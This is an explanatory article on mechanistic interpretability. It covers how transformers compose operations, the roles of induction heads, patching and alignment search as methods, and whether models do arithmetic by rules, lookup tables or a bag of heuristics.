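# How neural networks combine learned operations internally: the mechanistic evidence

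## The question, and the parts of a network where the answer lies

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters until the network's outputs fit a body of examples. Developers choose the network's design and training procedure, but they do not write the steps by which the trained network gets from an input to an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those steps by examining and changing a network's internal states. One of its questions is whether and how a network combines operations that it has learned separately.

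A language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, may correctly continue the prompt "the capital of the state that contains Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. The model may do something similar, it may have stored the whole association during training, or it may use several rough rules that all happen to lead to Austin.

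### Composition, lookup and heuristics

If *f* is the operation that takes a city to its state, and *g* is the operation that takes a state to its capital, then composition means computing *g*(*f*(*x*)) by first computing *f*(*x*) and then applying *g* to the result. When *x* is Dallas, *f*(*x*) is Texas, an intermediate value that the network has to produce even though the word never appears in the output. The definition doesn't specify how the network carries out *f* and *g*. Both may be stored facts, since nobody can derive Texas from the name "Dallas".

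Lookup means producing an answer from a stored association between a particular input and its output, with no general rule. A network that looked up the whole answer would hold an entry linking the Dallas question directly to Austin, without using Texas. Suppose a network has to answer 20 questions (capital, governor, largest river and so on) about the state containing each of 1,000 cities. Storing every answer directly takes 20,000 entries, while composition takes 2,000, with 1,000 linking each city to its state and 20 for each of the 50 states.

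A heuristic is a partial rule that gives the right answer for some inputs and a wrong answer, or none, for others. The rule "name the largest city in the state" gives the correct state capital for Savannah (Atlanta) and Tucson (Phoenix), but for Dallas it gives Houston instead of Austin. Several heuristics can also produce the right answer by adding their effects. One might raise the score of every state capital when the word "capital" appears, and another might raise the score of every place in Texas when "Dallas" appears. Austin is the only name that gets both increases, so it scores highest, even though no step worked out the capital of Texas.

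A network can use more than one of these processes on the same input. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku used both a two-step route through Texas and a shortcut to complete the Dallas prompt.

### Why correct answers do not settle it

The difficulty is easy to quantify for arithmetic. A table of the sums of two single digits has 10 × 10 = 100 entries, and schoolchildren memorise it. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so a table of their sums has 900 × 900 = 810,000 entries. This is still a small table for a network. Each sum lies between 200 and 1,998 and fits in 11 bits, so the whole table needs about 8.9 million bits. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on data that included random sequences, which a model can only memorise.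 They estimated that models of the GPT family hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate the table fits into roughly 2.5 million parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a lower estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which would raise the figure to about 4.5 million. The largest models that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters.

A network's size can rule out a lookup table only for longer numbers. A complete table for six-digit addition would have 810 billion entries and fill nearly five trillion parameters, so a much smaller network that adds six-digit numbers reliably cannot be using one. It could still be using heuristics. One such rule adds each column of digits and ignores every carry from the units and the tens. It turns 412 + 305 into 717, which is right, and 347 + 285 into 522, which is wrong by 110. Among the 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers,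 this rule gives the correct sum for 245,025, or about 30%. Other partial rules could cover the remaining cases. A network with a full table, a network that carries properly and a network with enough overlapping heuristics would then return the same 810,000 answers, so testing every pair would not distinguish them.

Researchers learn more by controlling the training data. They can test the network on held-out combinations, whose parts all occurred in training but never together. For addition, they could train on 729,000 of the pairs and hold out 81,000, making sure that every number still appears in some training pair. For facts, they could train on "Dallas is in Texas" and "the capital of Texas is Austin", along with combined questions about other cities, and hold out the combined question about Dallas. A pure table has no entry for a held-out combination, so success well above chance shows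 that the network has learned something beyond the table.

Testing a network on withheld cases does not show what it has learned, because a heuristic applies to unseen cases as readily as to seen ones. The rule without carries would also score about 30% on a random sample of withheld sums. With large language models, it is also hard to guarantee that a combination is missing from the training text, because that text comes from the web. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that a single copy of a test in the training text can inflate a model's score. They add that two models can give identical outputs while one relies on robust features of the input and the other on brittle shortcuts, and that testing on held-out inputs cannot identify which mechanism a model has.

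*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this limit exactly with two small networks, one with feedback among its units and one in which signals run only forwards along a chain. At a chosen delay, the two respond to every input with exactly the same output probabilities, so no number of trials that set the input and read the output at that delay can distinguish them. Recording a single interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials. The paper also describes 30 networks trained to report whether the number of ones in a sequence so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of units that carried the running answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This difference is milder than the one between a table and a composed computation, but only measurements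 inside the networks could reveal it.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the networks in the following sections are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors pass through a series of layers. In a standard model, each layer has an attention part followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) part.

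Layers do not overwrite the vectors. Each part reads the vector at a token position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. This running vector is the residual stream. If *x* is the starting vector at some position, and *a* and *m* are the contributions of the attention and MLP parts, then after *n* layers the stream at that position holds

x + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

(This leaves out a rescaling step that real models apply before each part.) Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel that every layer uses but that does no processing itself. Different components can write in different directions of the same space without disturbing one another, and what a component writes stays there unless a later one removes it. A composed computation would have to leave a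 trace in the stream, because some component must write the intermediate value there and a later one must read it.

Attention heads move information between positions. Every layer has several, working in parallel, and each does two jobs that Elhage and colleagues showed can be studied separately. One is choosing where to look. For the position *i* that receives information, the head gives each position *j*, up to and including *i* itself, a score

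score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ

where *M* is a matrix fixed by training. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights *A*ᵢⱼ that add up to one. The other job is determining what to copy. A second matrix, *C*, picks out part of the vector at each source position, and the head adds the weighted sum to the stream at *i*:

output at i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ C xⱼ

Researchers call *M* the QK circuit because it combines a "query" computed at the receiving position with a "key" computed at the source. They call *C* the OV circuit because it combines a "value" matrix with an "output" matrix. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) illustrates the division with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The QK circuit directs attention to "Sally", and the OV circuit brings the information about "Sally" to the position of the second "Aunt".

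MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, whose entries are the activations of its neurons. It applies a nonlinear function to each entry, then multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. Barez and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, whereas MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. MLP layers are therefore likely to be involved in steps such as "Dallas to Texas". They hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and are much harder to interpret than attention heads, mostly because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things.

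At the end, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a final matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Since this matrix acts on a sum, researchers can split a logit into the direct contributions of individual heads and MLP layers, if they again ignore the rescaling.

### Two heads in sequence: the induction head

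A single layer working alone is a useful baseline. Elhage and colleagues studied small transformers with attention heads and no MLP layers, and found that the single-layer ones amount to look-up tables. A head links an earlier token and the current token to a likely next one, so "keep" followed later by "in" raises the score of "mind". Because the head stores where to look separately from what to copy, its table contains characteristic mistakes. A head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

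With two layers, a head can read what an earlier head wrote, and a different kind of mechanism appears. Suppose the text contains token A, directly followed by token B, and some time later A comes up again. A good guess is that B will follow once more. An induction head makes this prediction with the help of a head in an earlier layer:

1. At every position, the earlier head attends to the token just before and copies its identity forward. Researchers call it a previous-token head. The stream at the position of B now holds two pieces of information: the token here is B, and the token before it was A.
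2. At the second A, where the model has to predict the next token, the induction head forms a query from the current token, A.
3. The induction head computes its keys from the information that the previous-token head wrote. The key at the position of B therefore encodes A. It matches the query, and that position gets most of the attention.
4. The OV circuit of the induction head copies the identity of the token at that position, B, and raises the logit of B.

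This is composition in the sense defined above. The previous-token head computes *f*, which labels each position with the identity of the token before it. The induction head applies *g*, which finds the position with a matching label and copies the token there. The label is the intermediate value. The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer, because otherwise its output would not yet be in the stream when the induction head forms its keys.

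The rule works whatever A and B are, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call it an algorithm, in contrast to a memorised table of word statistics. The hardest test uses random tokens, because a vocabulary of about 50,000 allows 2.5 billion pairs, most of which never occur next to each other in ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues repeated a random sequence three times and found that the induction heads still attended to the right positions. They also found evidence in the parameters. In every induction head they identified, the matching and copying matrices both showed the mathematical signature of mapping tokens to themselves, as the four steps require. They later found a bug in their software and corrected one diagram. The link to the previous-token head remained as important as before, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head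 that attends to the last several tokens, so even this small model departs slightly from the four steps.

Training experiments fit the same account. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reduces the task to matching and copying random vectors. Just as the two-layer network began to solve this task, heads in its first layer became previous-token heads and heads in its second became induction heads, while networks with one layer failed at the task.

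In larger models, researchers have switched heads off to test what they do. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance, so something else in it was helping. Removing equal numbers of other heads made little difference. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tests whether induction depends on the earlier step by removing previous-token heads. Accuracy on an induction task fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B and from 1% to zero in OLMo 1B, while removing random heads did not lower it. However, accuracy was low to begin with, and in a third model, OLMoE, removing random heads also cut it, from 4.8% to 1.3%, while removing previous-token heads cut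 it to 0.3%.

Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads account for most of a language model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. They have strong causal evidence for this in small models without MLP layers, but describe their evidence for large models as mainly correlational. In large models, the heads form during the same short stretch of training in which most of the ability appears.

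## Reading and changing a network's internal state

Removing a head can show that a network needs it, but not what it contributes. Researchers can test whether a network computes and uses a particular intermediate value by stating what the value should be, looking for it inside the network, changing it, and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out a version of this procedure using a network that adds three numbers.

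### Stating the hypothesis

The hypothesis is a small causal diagram, which lists some variables and shows which ones determine which others. If the network adds *x* and *y* first and then adds *z*, the diagram is

x, y → s = x + y

s, z → answer = s + z

In the diagram, *x* and *y* can affect the answer only through the intermediate value *s*. Other networks might add *y* and *z* first, or add all three numbers in one step, and they would also answer 9 when given (3 + 4) + 2. If a network follows the diagram, changing *s* from 7 to 6 partway through should change its answer to 8. To test this, researchers also need a candidate location for *s*, such as part of the vector at one layer and token position.

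### Reading a value

Decoding helps find that location. The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers run the network on many sums, record the vector *h* at one place, and fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w · h + b* comes as close as possible to *s*. They then test the probe on sums they left out of the fitting. A linear probe misses values the network encodes nonlinearly. A more flexible probe may find them, but it may also memorise its training examples, so researchers often train the same probe on random labels to see how much it can memorise.

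A probe can also compute something that the network has not. If the vector holds 3 and 4 separately, a linear probe can read both and add them to output 7, since addition is a weighted sum.

The logit lens applies the matrix that produces a language model's logits to a vector from an earlier layer, so it needs no fitting. If a model uses Texas as an intermediate step in completing the Dallas prompt, "Texas" may score highly in a middle layer before "Austin" scores higher in a later layer. The tool can miss values that no single token expresses, such as "carry the one", and values that lie in directions that don't affect the matrix's output.

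Patchscopes use a language model to describe a vector in words. Researchers copy the vector into a placeholder position in a second prompt, such as one that asks the model to repeat or describe an item, and let the model continue. The answer can be several words long, but the model may work out part of the answer during the second run. If the vector holds only "Dallas" and the second prompt asks for a state, the model may answer "Texas" even if it never produced Texas in the original run.

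### Changing the value

Patching means saving an activation from one run, the source, and writing it over the corresponding activation in another, the base. In an interchange intervention, researchers make the same replacement in the network and in the diagram, and compare the two answers.

Take (3 + 4) + 2 as the base and (1 + 5) + 8 as the source:

1. Run the network on the source. It answers 14. Save the activation at the location under test, which should hold 6.
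2. Run the network on the base as far as that location, which should hold 7. Replace the activation with the saved one.
3. Let the rest of the network run. The third number is still 2, so a network that composes the two additions should answer 6 + 2 = 8.

Other answers are informative too, because with these numbers each possible content of the location leads to a different total:

| What the location carries | Answer after the swap |
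|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 |
| *x* only | 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 |
| *y* only | 3 + 5 + 2 = 10 |
| *z* only | 3 + 4 + 8 = 15 |
| *x* and *y* | 1 + 5 + 2 = 8 |
| *x* and *z* | 1 + 4 + 8 = 13 |
| *y* and *z* | 3 + 5 + 8 = 16 |
| All three | 1 + 5 + 8 = 14 |

A single swap could give the right answer by luck, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The share of pairs on which the network and the diagram agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

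An answer of 8 does not prove that the location holds the sum of 1 and 5, because a location that held the two numbers separately would produce the same answer. Researchers can check by looking for a smaller part of the location that carries *x* alone. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes such a check on two tasks. In one, an apparent representation of whether one word entails another consisted of representations of the individual words. In the other, a representation of whether two items are equal did not break down into representations of the individual items, which is much better evidence that the network had computed a new value.

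In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried the addition test on a real language model. They trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly. Then they tested seven diagrams at every layer, one for each row of the table except the first. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, only the diagram for the full total fitted. In between, *x* + *y* fitted better than the other two partial sums, probably because the model reads from left to right, so it can use *x* but not *z* when it processes *y*. But no partial sum fitted perfectly, and the researchers concluded that the model represents different quantities for different inputs at these layers. The diagram for the full total scored perfectly at every layer, including early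 ones where the model had not yet added anything. The part of the state they swapped was large enough to carry all three inputs.

A good score for one diagram does not rule out the others. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), discussed below, cites *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for the finding that many algorithms can fit the same network. This is a reason to test rival diagrams on the same layers, as Pîslar and colleagues did.

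### Paths, removals and distributed values

Patching an attention head's output may change the answer by many routes through the residual stream, so researchers use path patching to test one route. To test the link between a previous-token head and an induction head, they can save the previous-token head's output from a different text and substitute it only where the induction head computes its keys. They then patch the induction head's resulting output into an otherwise normal run. If the prediction changes, the model was using this link. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a general definition of such nested operations, which set a variable to the value it would have under another intervention. A later section covers automated circuit discovery, which extends the search to whole networks of connections.

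Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs. Kadem and Zheng (2026) note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that using the average is less likely to put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. They also point out that if two attention heads do the same job, removing either one may have little effect while removing both has a large effect.

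Ablation and patching can rank the same components very differently. Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, gave GPT-2 small the prompt "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" and replaced the output of its first MLP layer with the output from a prompt about the location of the Cologne Carnival. "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions. Across 500 pairs of factual prompts, swapping this layer's output had 2.3 times the effect of zeroing it, on a measure based on the variance of the model's scores. Three standard importance measures had placed the layer between 9th and 13th of 24 components, and an investigator who relied on ablation alone could easily have overlooked it. The swap did much less damage when both prompts were about the same kind of fact, so the layer seems to carry information about what kind of fact is needed.

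The examples so far assume that the value has its own location, but networks often spread a value over many neurons that also encode other things. Suppose two neurons hold *a* = 4*s* + 3*z* and *b* = 3*s* − 4*z*, and the rest of the network computes the answer as (7*a* − *b*)/25, which equals *s* + *z*. The neurons hold 34 and 13 in the base run and 48 and −14 in the source run. Copying only the first neuron's value from the source run into the base run gives 12.92, and copying only the second's gives 10.08. Neither gives 8, the result of replacing *s* alone, although the network does use *s*.

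Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction, or a set of directions, that carries the value. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the basic operation: rotate both vectors into new coordinates, swap the chosen coordinates, and rotate back. If the rows of a matrix *R* are perpendicular directions of length one, the new vector is

h_new = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

DAS leaves the network unchanged and adjusts *R* by gradient descent until the network's answers after swaps match the diagram's predictions as closely as possible. In the example, the right direction is (4, 3)/5. Swapping along it changes *s* from 7 to 6 and leaves *z* at 2, so the neurons then hold 30 and 10, and the answer is (210 − 10)/25 = 8.

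### When the network holds a value but does not use it

Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network to show how decoding can mislead. Its three internal units compute *x* + *y*, *x* + *y* + *z*, and *z*. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. For (3 + 4) + 2, the units hold 7, 9 and 2. A probe reads the intermediate sum, 7, perfectly from the first unit, as the composed hypothesis predicts, but the network doesn't use that unit to produce its output.

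An interchange intervention reveals the mistake, because replacing the 7 with a 6 leaves the answer at 9 instead of changing it to 8. In a larger network, the same result could also mean that there is a second copy of the value elsewhere, so it is worth swapping the values at several candidate locations together before concluding that the network doesn't use the value.

### When the alignment map does the work

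DAS normally uses rotations, which can find only values that the network encodes linearly. Networks also encode some information nonlinearly, which more flexible maps between the network's state and the diagram's variables could find. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can make any network fit any algorithm for the task it solves, so the test can't show which algorithm the network uses.

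The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different internal states and that, at every layer, each possible output can be reached from some state. Because the internal state then identifies the whole input, a sufficiently flexible map can send each swapped combination to a state that produces the required answer. In effect, the map carries out the algorithm and the network only has to output the result.

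The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest had learned the task. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models with random parameters. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a flexible map scored almost perfectly on it throughout training. Linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely, though even they sometimes scored higher than the model.

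Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network exposes this failure. If the map fits the copy equally well, its score is not evidence about what training produced. Testing the map on new inputs provides a second check. When the researchers tested a flexible map on names it had not been trained on, its accuracy dropped sharply. They do not offer a principled rule for how flexible a map may be, so comparing scores across simple and complex maps is safer than reporting a single score.

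Restricting the search to linear maps does not fully solve the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The sum 27 + 64 requires a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so swapping the variable from the second sum into the first should turn 91 into 81. They could not find such a variable using rotations, but with a slightly more flexible linear map they found a two-dimensional part of the state where the swaps worked well.

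When the researchers removed this part of the state, however, the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional parts left it at 99.1% on average. The map had apparently joined two unrelated directions. The state's value along the first differed between sums with and without a carry, while moving the state along the second raised or lowered the answer by ten. Swapping a value along the first moved the state along the second, but the model did not seem to use this connection for addition. The small drop in accuracy is strong evidence of this but not proof, because models can compensate for missing parts.

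The researchers also tested a deliberately absurd hypothesis, that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural. The same kind of map made Pythia 1B appear to follow this rule. Testing an absurd variable alongside a plausible one, and removing whatever the search finds, are therefore useful checks on DAS.

Swaps can also push a network into states it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this problem. Guo and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing each source from the ten prompts most similar to the base in the model's confidence and in how much each layer contributed to the answer.

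### When a head attends as expected but does not cause the behaviour

Attention weights are easy to display, so researchers often choose candidate heads by where they attend. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested how well this works in three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE sends each token through 8 of 64 alternative MLP blocks, called experts. The models had to name the recipient of a gift in sentences like the one about Juana, pick a year later than a given one, continue sequences such as the days of the week, and recall which of two people lives in which city.

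For each task, Xu chose the five heads that best showed the expected pattern, such as attending from the end of the sentence to the recipient's name. Xu then replaced their outputs with averages and measured the change in accuracy. As a control, Xu removed five other heads from the same layers. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with the control in brackets. In the first three rows, the control is an average over ten random choices.

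| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient | +7 (+2.7) | −17 (−9.6) | −18 (−0.5) |
| Pick a later year | −69 (0) | −1 (0) | −5 (0) |
| Continue a sequence | −38 (−21.0) | −81 (−57.5) | −2 (−21.3) |
| Recall a city | +37 (−7.6) | −27 (+6.0) | −9 (about −6) |

The pattern identified the right heads for choosing a year in Pythia. But in the recipient task, Pythia's accuracy rose when Xu removed the heads that attended to the correct name. Removing its previous-token heads instead cut accuracy by 82 points, from 90.4%. Xu suggests that the early layers had already determined the answer and that the later heads only read it. But removing heads together can reveal a backup route that removing them separately misses. When Xu removed the later heads along with those that attend to the repeated name, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the model favoured the wrong name on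 average.

The control was essential for OLMo's sequence task, because removing the five heads, all in the first layer, lowered accuracy by 81 points, while removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average. Accuracy alone can also hide an effect. In OLMo's year task, ablation lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points but shrank the gap between the average logits of correct and incorrect years by about 2, from about 5. Researchers who run ablations should therefore report both accuracy and the logit gap.

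On the city task, removing the five heads that seemed to find the right city raised Pythia's accuracy from 49% to 86%. Removing any one of them raised it by 13 to 23 points. Four of the five attend mostly to the first token, whatever the text. Xu excluded heads of this type and found another group in Pythia whose removal lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same filter failed in OLMo, where some first-token heads helped with the task. Removing heads one at a time was more reliable because it separated the heads that helped from those that interfered.

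No two of the twelve combinations of task and model had the same leading group of heads with a similar effect. Previous-token heads mattered most in OLMoE on three of the four tasks, but removing them improved its accuracy on the recipient task by 26 points. Xu tested only one trained copy of each model, so some of these differences may come from chance in training. Still, finding a circuit in one model can suggest, but not establish, that another model uses it, even when both models give the same answers.

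## Deciding whether an operation is a rule, a stored table or a set of heuristics

The tests in the previous section start from a hypothesis. For a single operation such as addition, the main candidates are a general rule, a stored table and a set of heuristics. Small networks trained on modular addition give the clearest example of a rule. Modular addition divides a sum by a fixed number, the modulus, and keeps the remainder. A 12-hour clock uses modulus 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

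### Adding numbers as angles

The numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 can be placed around a circle so that each number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *p* is the modulus and *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers wind around the circle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and full turns don't change the position on the circle, just as multiples of *p* don't change the sum modulo *p*.

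A network can store each angle as a cosine and a sine. Two trigonometric identities give the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity gives every possible answer *c* a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

If *p* is prime, the score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. The last step is easy for a network because cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants that the output weights can hold. The first two identities are harder because they multiply a quantity that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. A weighted sum cannot do this, so the network has to use its attention heads or MLP neurons.

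For example, the right answer to 5 + 4 with modulus 7 is 2. At frequency 1, each step is about 51.4°, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The angles add up to 462.9°, or 102.9° after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 2. The table shows the scores at all three distinct frequencies.

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
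| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

At each frequency, a different pair of wrong answers scores fairly close to the right one, so adding the scores across frequencies puts 2 clearly ahead. Adding them matters more when the modulus is large. With modulus 113, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998.

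### How a network moved from a table to the rule

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues identified this algorithm in a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly.

The evidence came from both the network's parameters and interventions on it. The vectors for the numbers varied at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of these. In 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing all 433 activations with the formulas' values left accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits sharply raised the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes.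 Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%.

The network did not start with this algorithm. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on unseen pairs, and its accuracy on them rose sharply only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They measured how well each version did with only the five frequencies, and how badly it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although its accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. That accuracy rose over the next 4,600 passes, as the network lost the memorised answers, so the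 apparently sudden change came after the rule had formed.

Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. The rule needs smaller parameters than a table of thousands of answers, so the penalty gradually shifts the network towards the rule. Barez and colleagues describe two predictions of this account that experiments later confirmed. A network that has generalised can go back to memorising if training continues on too little data, and a network trained on an intermediate amount of data may generalise late and only partly.

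But weight decay is not always necessary. Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained a network without it on 80% of the pairs and got perfect accuracy on the rest. Nanda and colleagues' networks, which saw much less data, did not generalise without weight decay or a similar penalty. Hwang and Park instead emphasise symmetries such as *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*. Across 20 training runs per task, networks generalised once their predictions for symmetrical inputs had become similar enough.

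Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* why training produces frequencies. In a complete table of modular sums, raising *a* by one shifts every answer by one. Waves keep their shape under this shift, so early in training each frequency grows almost independently of the others. The fastest-growing frequency in a neuron comes to dominate it, if it grows fast enough to overcome weight decay.

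### A second algorithm on the same circles

A circle in a network's vectors does not prove that the network uses the identities above. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of transformer to add modulo 59. The one with ordinary attention used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other had fixed attention weights, so it could not use attention to multiply. It also arranged the numbers in circles but added them by a different method, called the Pizza.

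The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two numbers' positions on the circle. The midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)]

The part in square brackets depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network only has to find the line, which resembles finding the right slice of a pizza. The factor in front can be negative, which puts some midpoints on the opposite side of the centre, but taking absolute values deals with this and is easy for MLP neurons. The score for each answer is then

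|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the method unreliable for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. An odd modulus such as 59 has no exactly opposite pairs, but nearly opposite ones still have very weak scores.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. The right answer's logit depended strongly on the difference between the two inputs in the Pizza network, but not in the Clock network. When they kept only one circle of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 32.8% with that one circle to 91.4% with three, because pairs of inputs that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not nearly opposite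 on the others.

A single Pizza circle behaves like a heuristic because it works for some input pairs and fails for others. Several circles together come close to a general rule. The difference between a rule and a set of heuristics can depend on how well each partial rule handles the cases where others fail.

### A bag of heuristics in language models

A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text and may not learn a single method for it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the four basic operations in two Llama 3 models, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, an older open model. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a table of answers.

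The first step was to use patching to find the circuit for prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where the middle and later MLP layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96, measured using the correct answer's logit. This shows that the circuit includes most of the components that matter, but not how those components calculate the answer.

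To find out, they took the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers, 3,200 for each operation, and classified them in three steps:

1. For every pair of numbers, multiply the neuron's activation by the amount its output favours the correct answer.
2. List the pairs for which this contribution is largest.
3. Compare the list with the pairs that a candidate heuristic should cover, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer is between 150 and 180". If the overlap is more than 60%, assign the neuron to that heuristic.

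This procedure matched 91% of the neurons to at least one heuristic. Several such neurons could together find 226 − 68 = 158 without any of them calculating the exact answer. For example, a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 would leave 31 possibilities, and one for answers ending in 8 would reduce these to 158, 168 and 178. A neuron for answers between 140 and 160 would then favour 158.

Experiments that removed neurons supported this account. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on the prompts that heuristic should cover, and by less on other prompts. The model still answered many of the affected prompts correctly, partly because other heuristics also contributed to the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when they removed neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same prompt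 than when they removed the same number from heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

Prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The model's mistakes therefore did not come from having too few heuristics. The researchers also followed Pythia from training step 23,000, when it first did well at arithmetic, to step 143,000. The heuristics accumulated gradually, with no change like grokking, and those that remained at the end already accounted for most of the heuristics' effect at earlier stages.

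The researchers chose the categories by looking at patterns of activity, and a neuron needed only 60% overlap to match one. This is an important weakness in the classification, because a neuron that was part of a more general calculation could also match, especially if its activity rose and fell regularly with the last digit.

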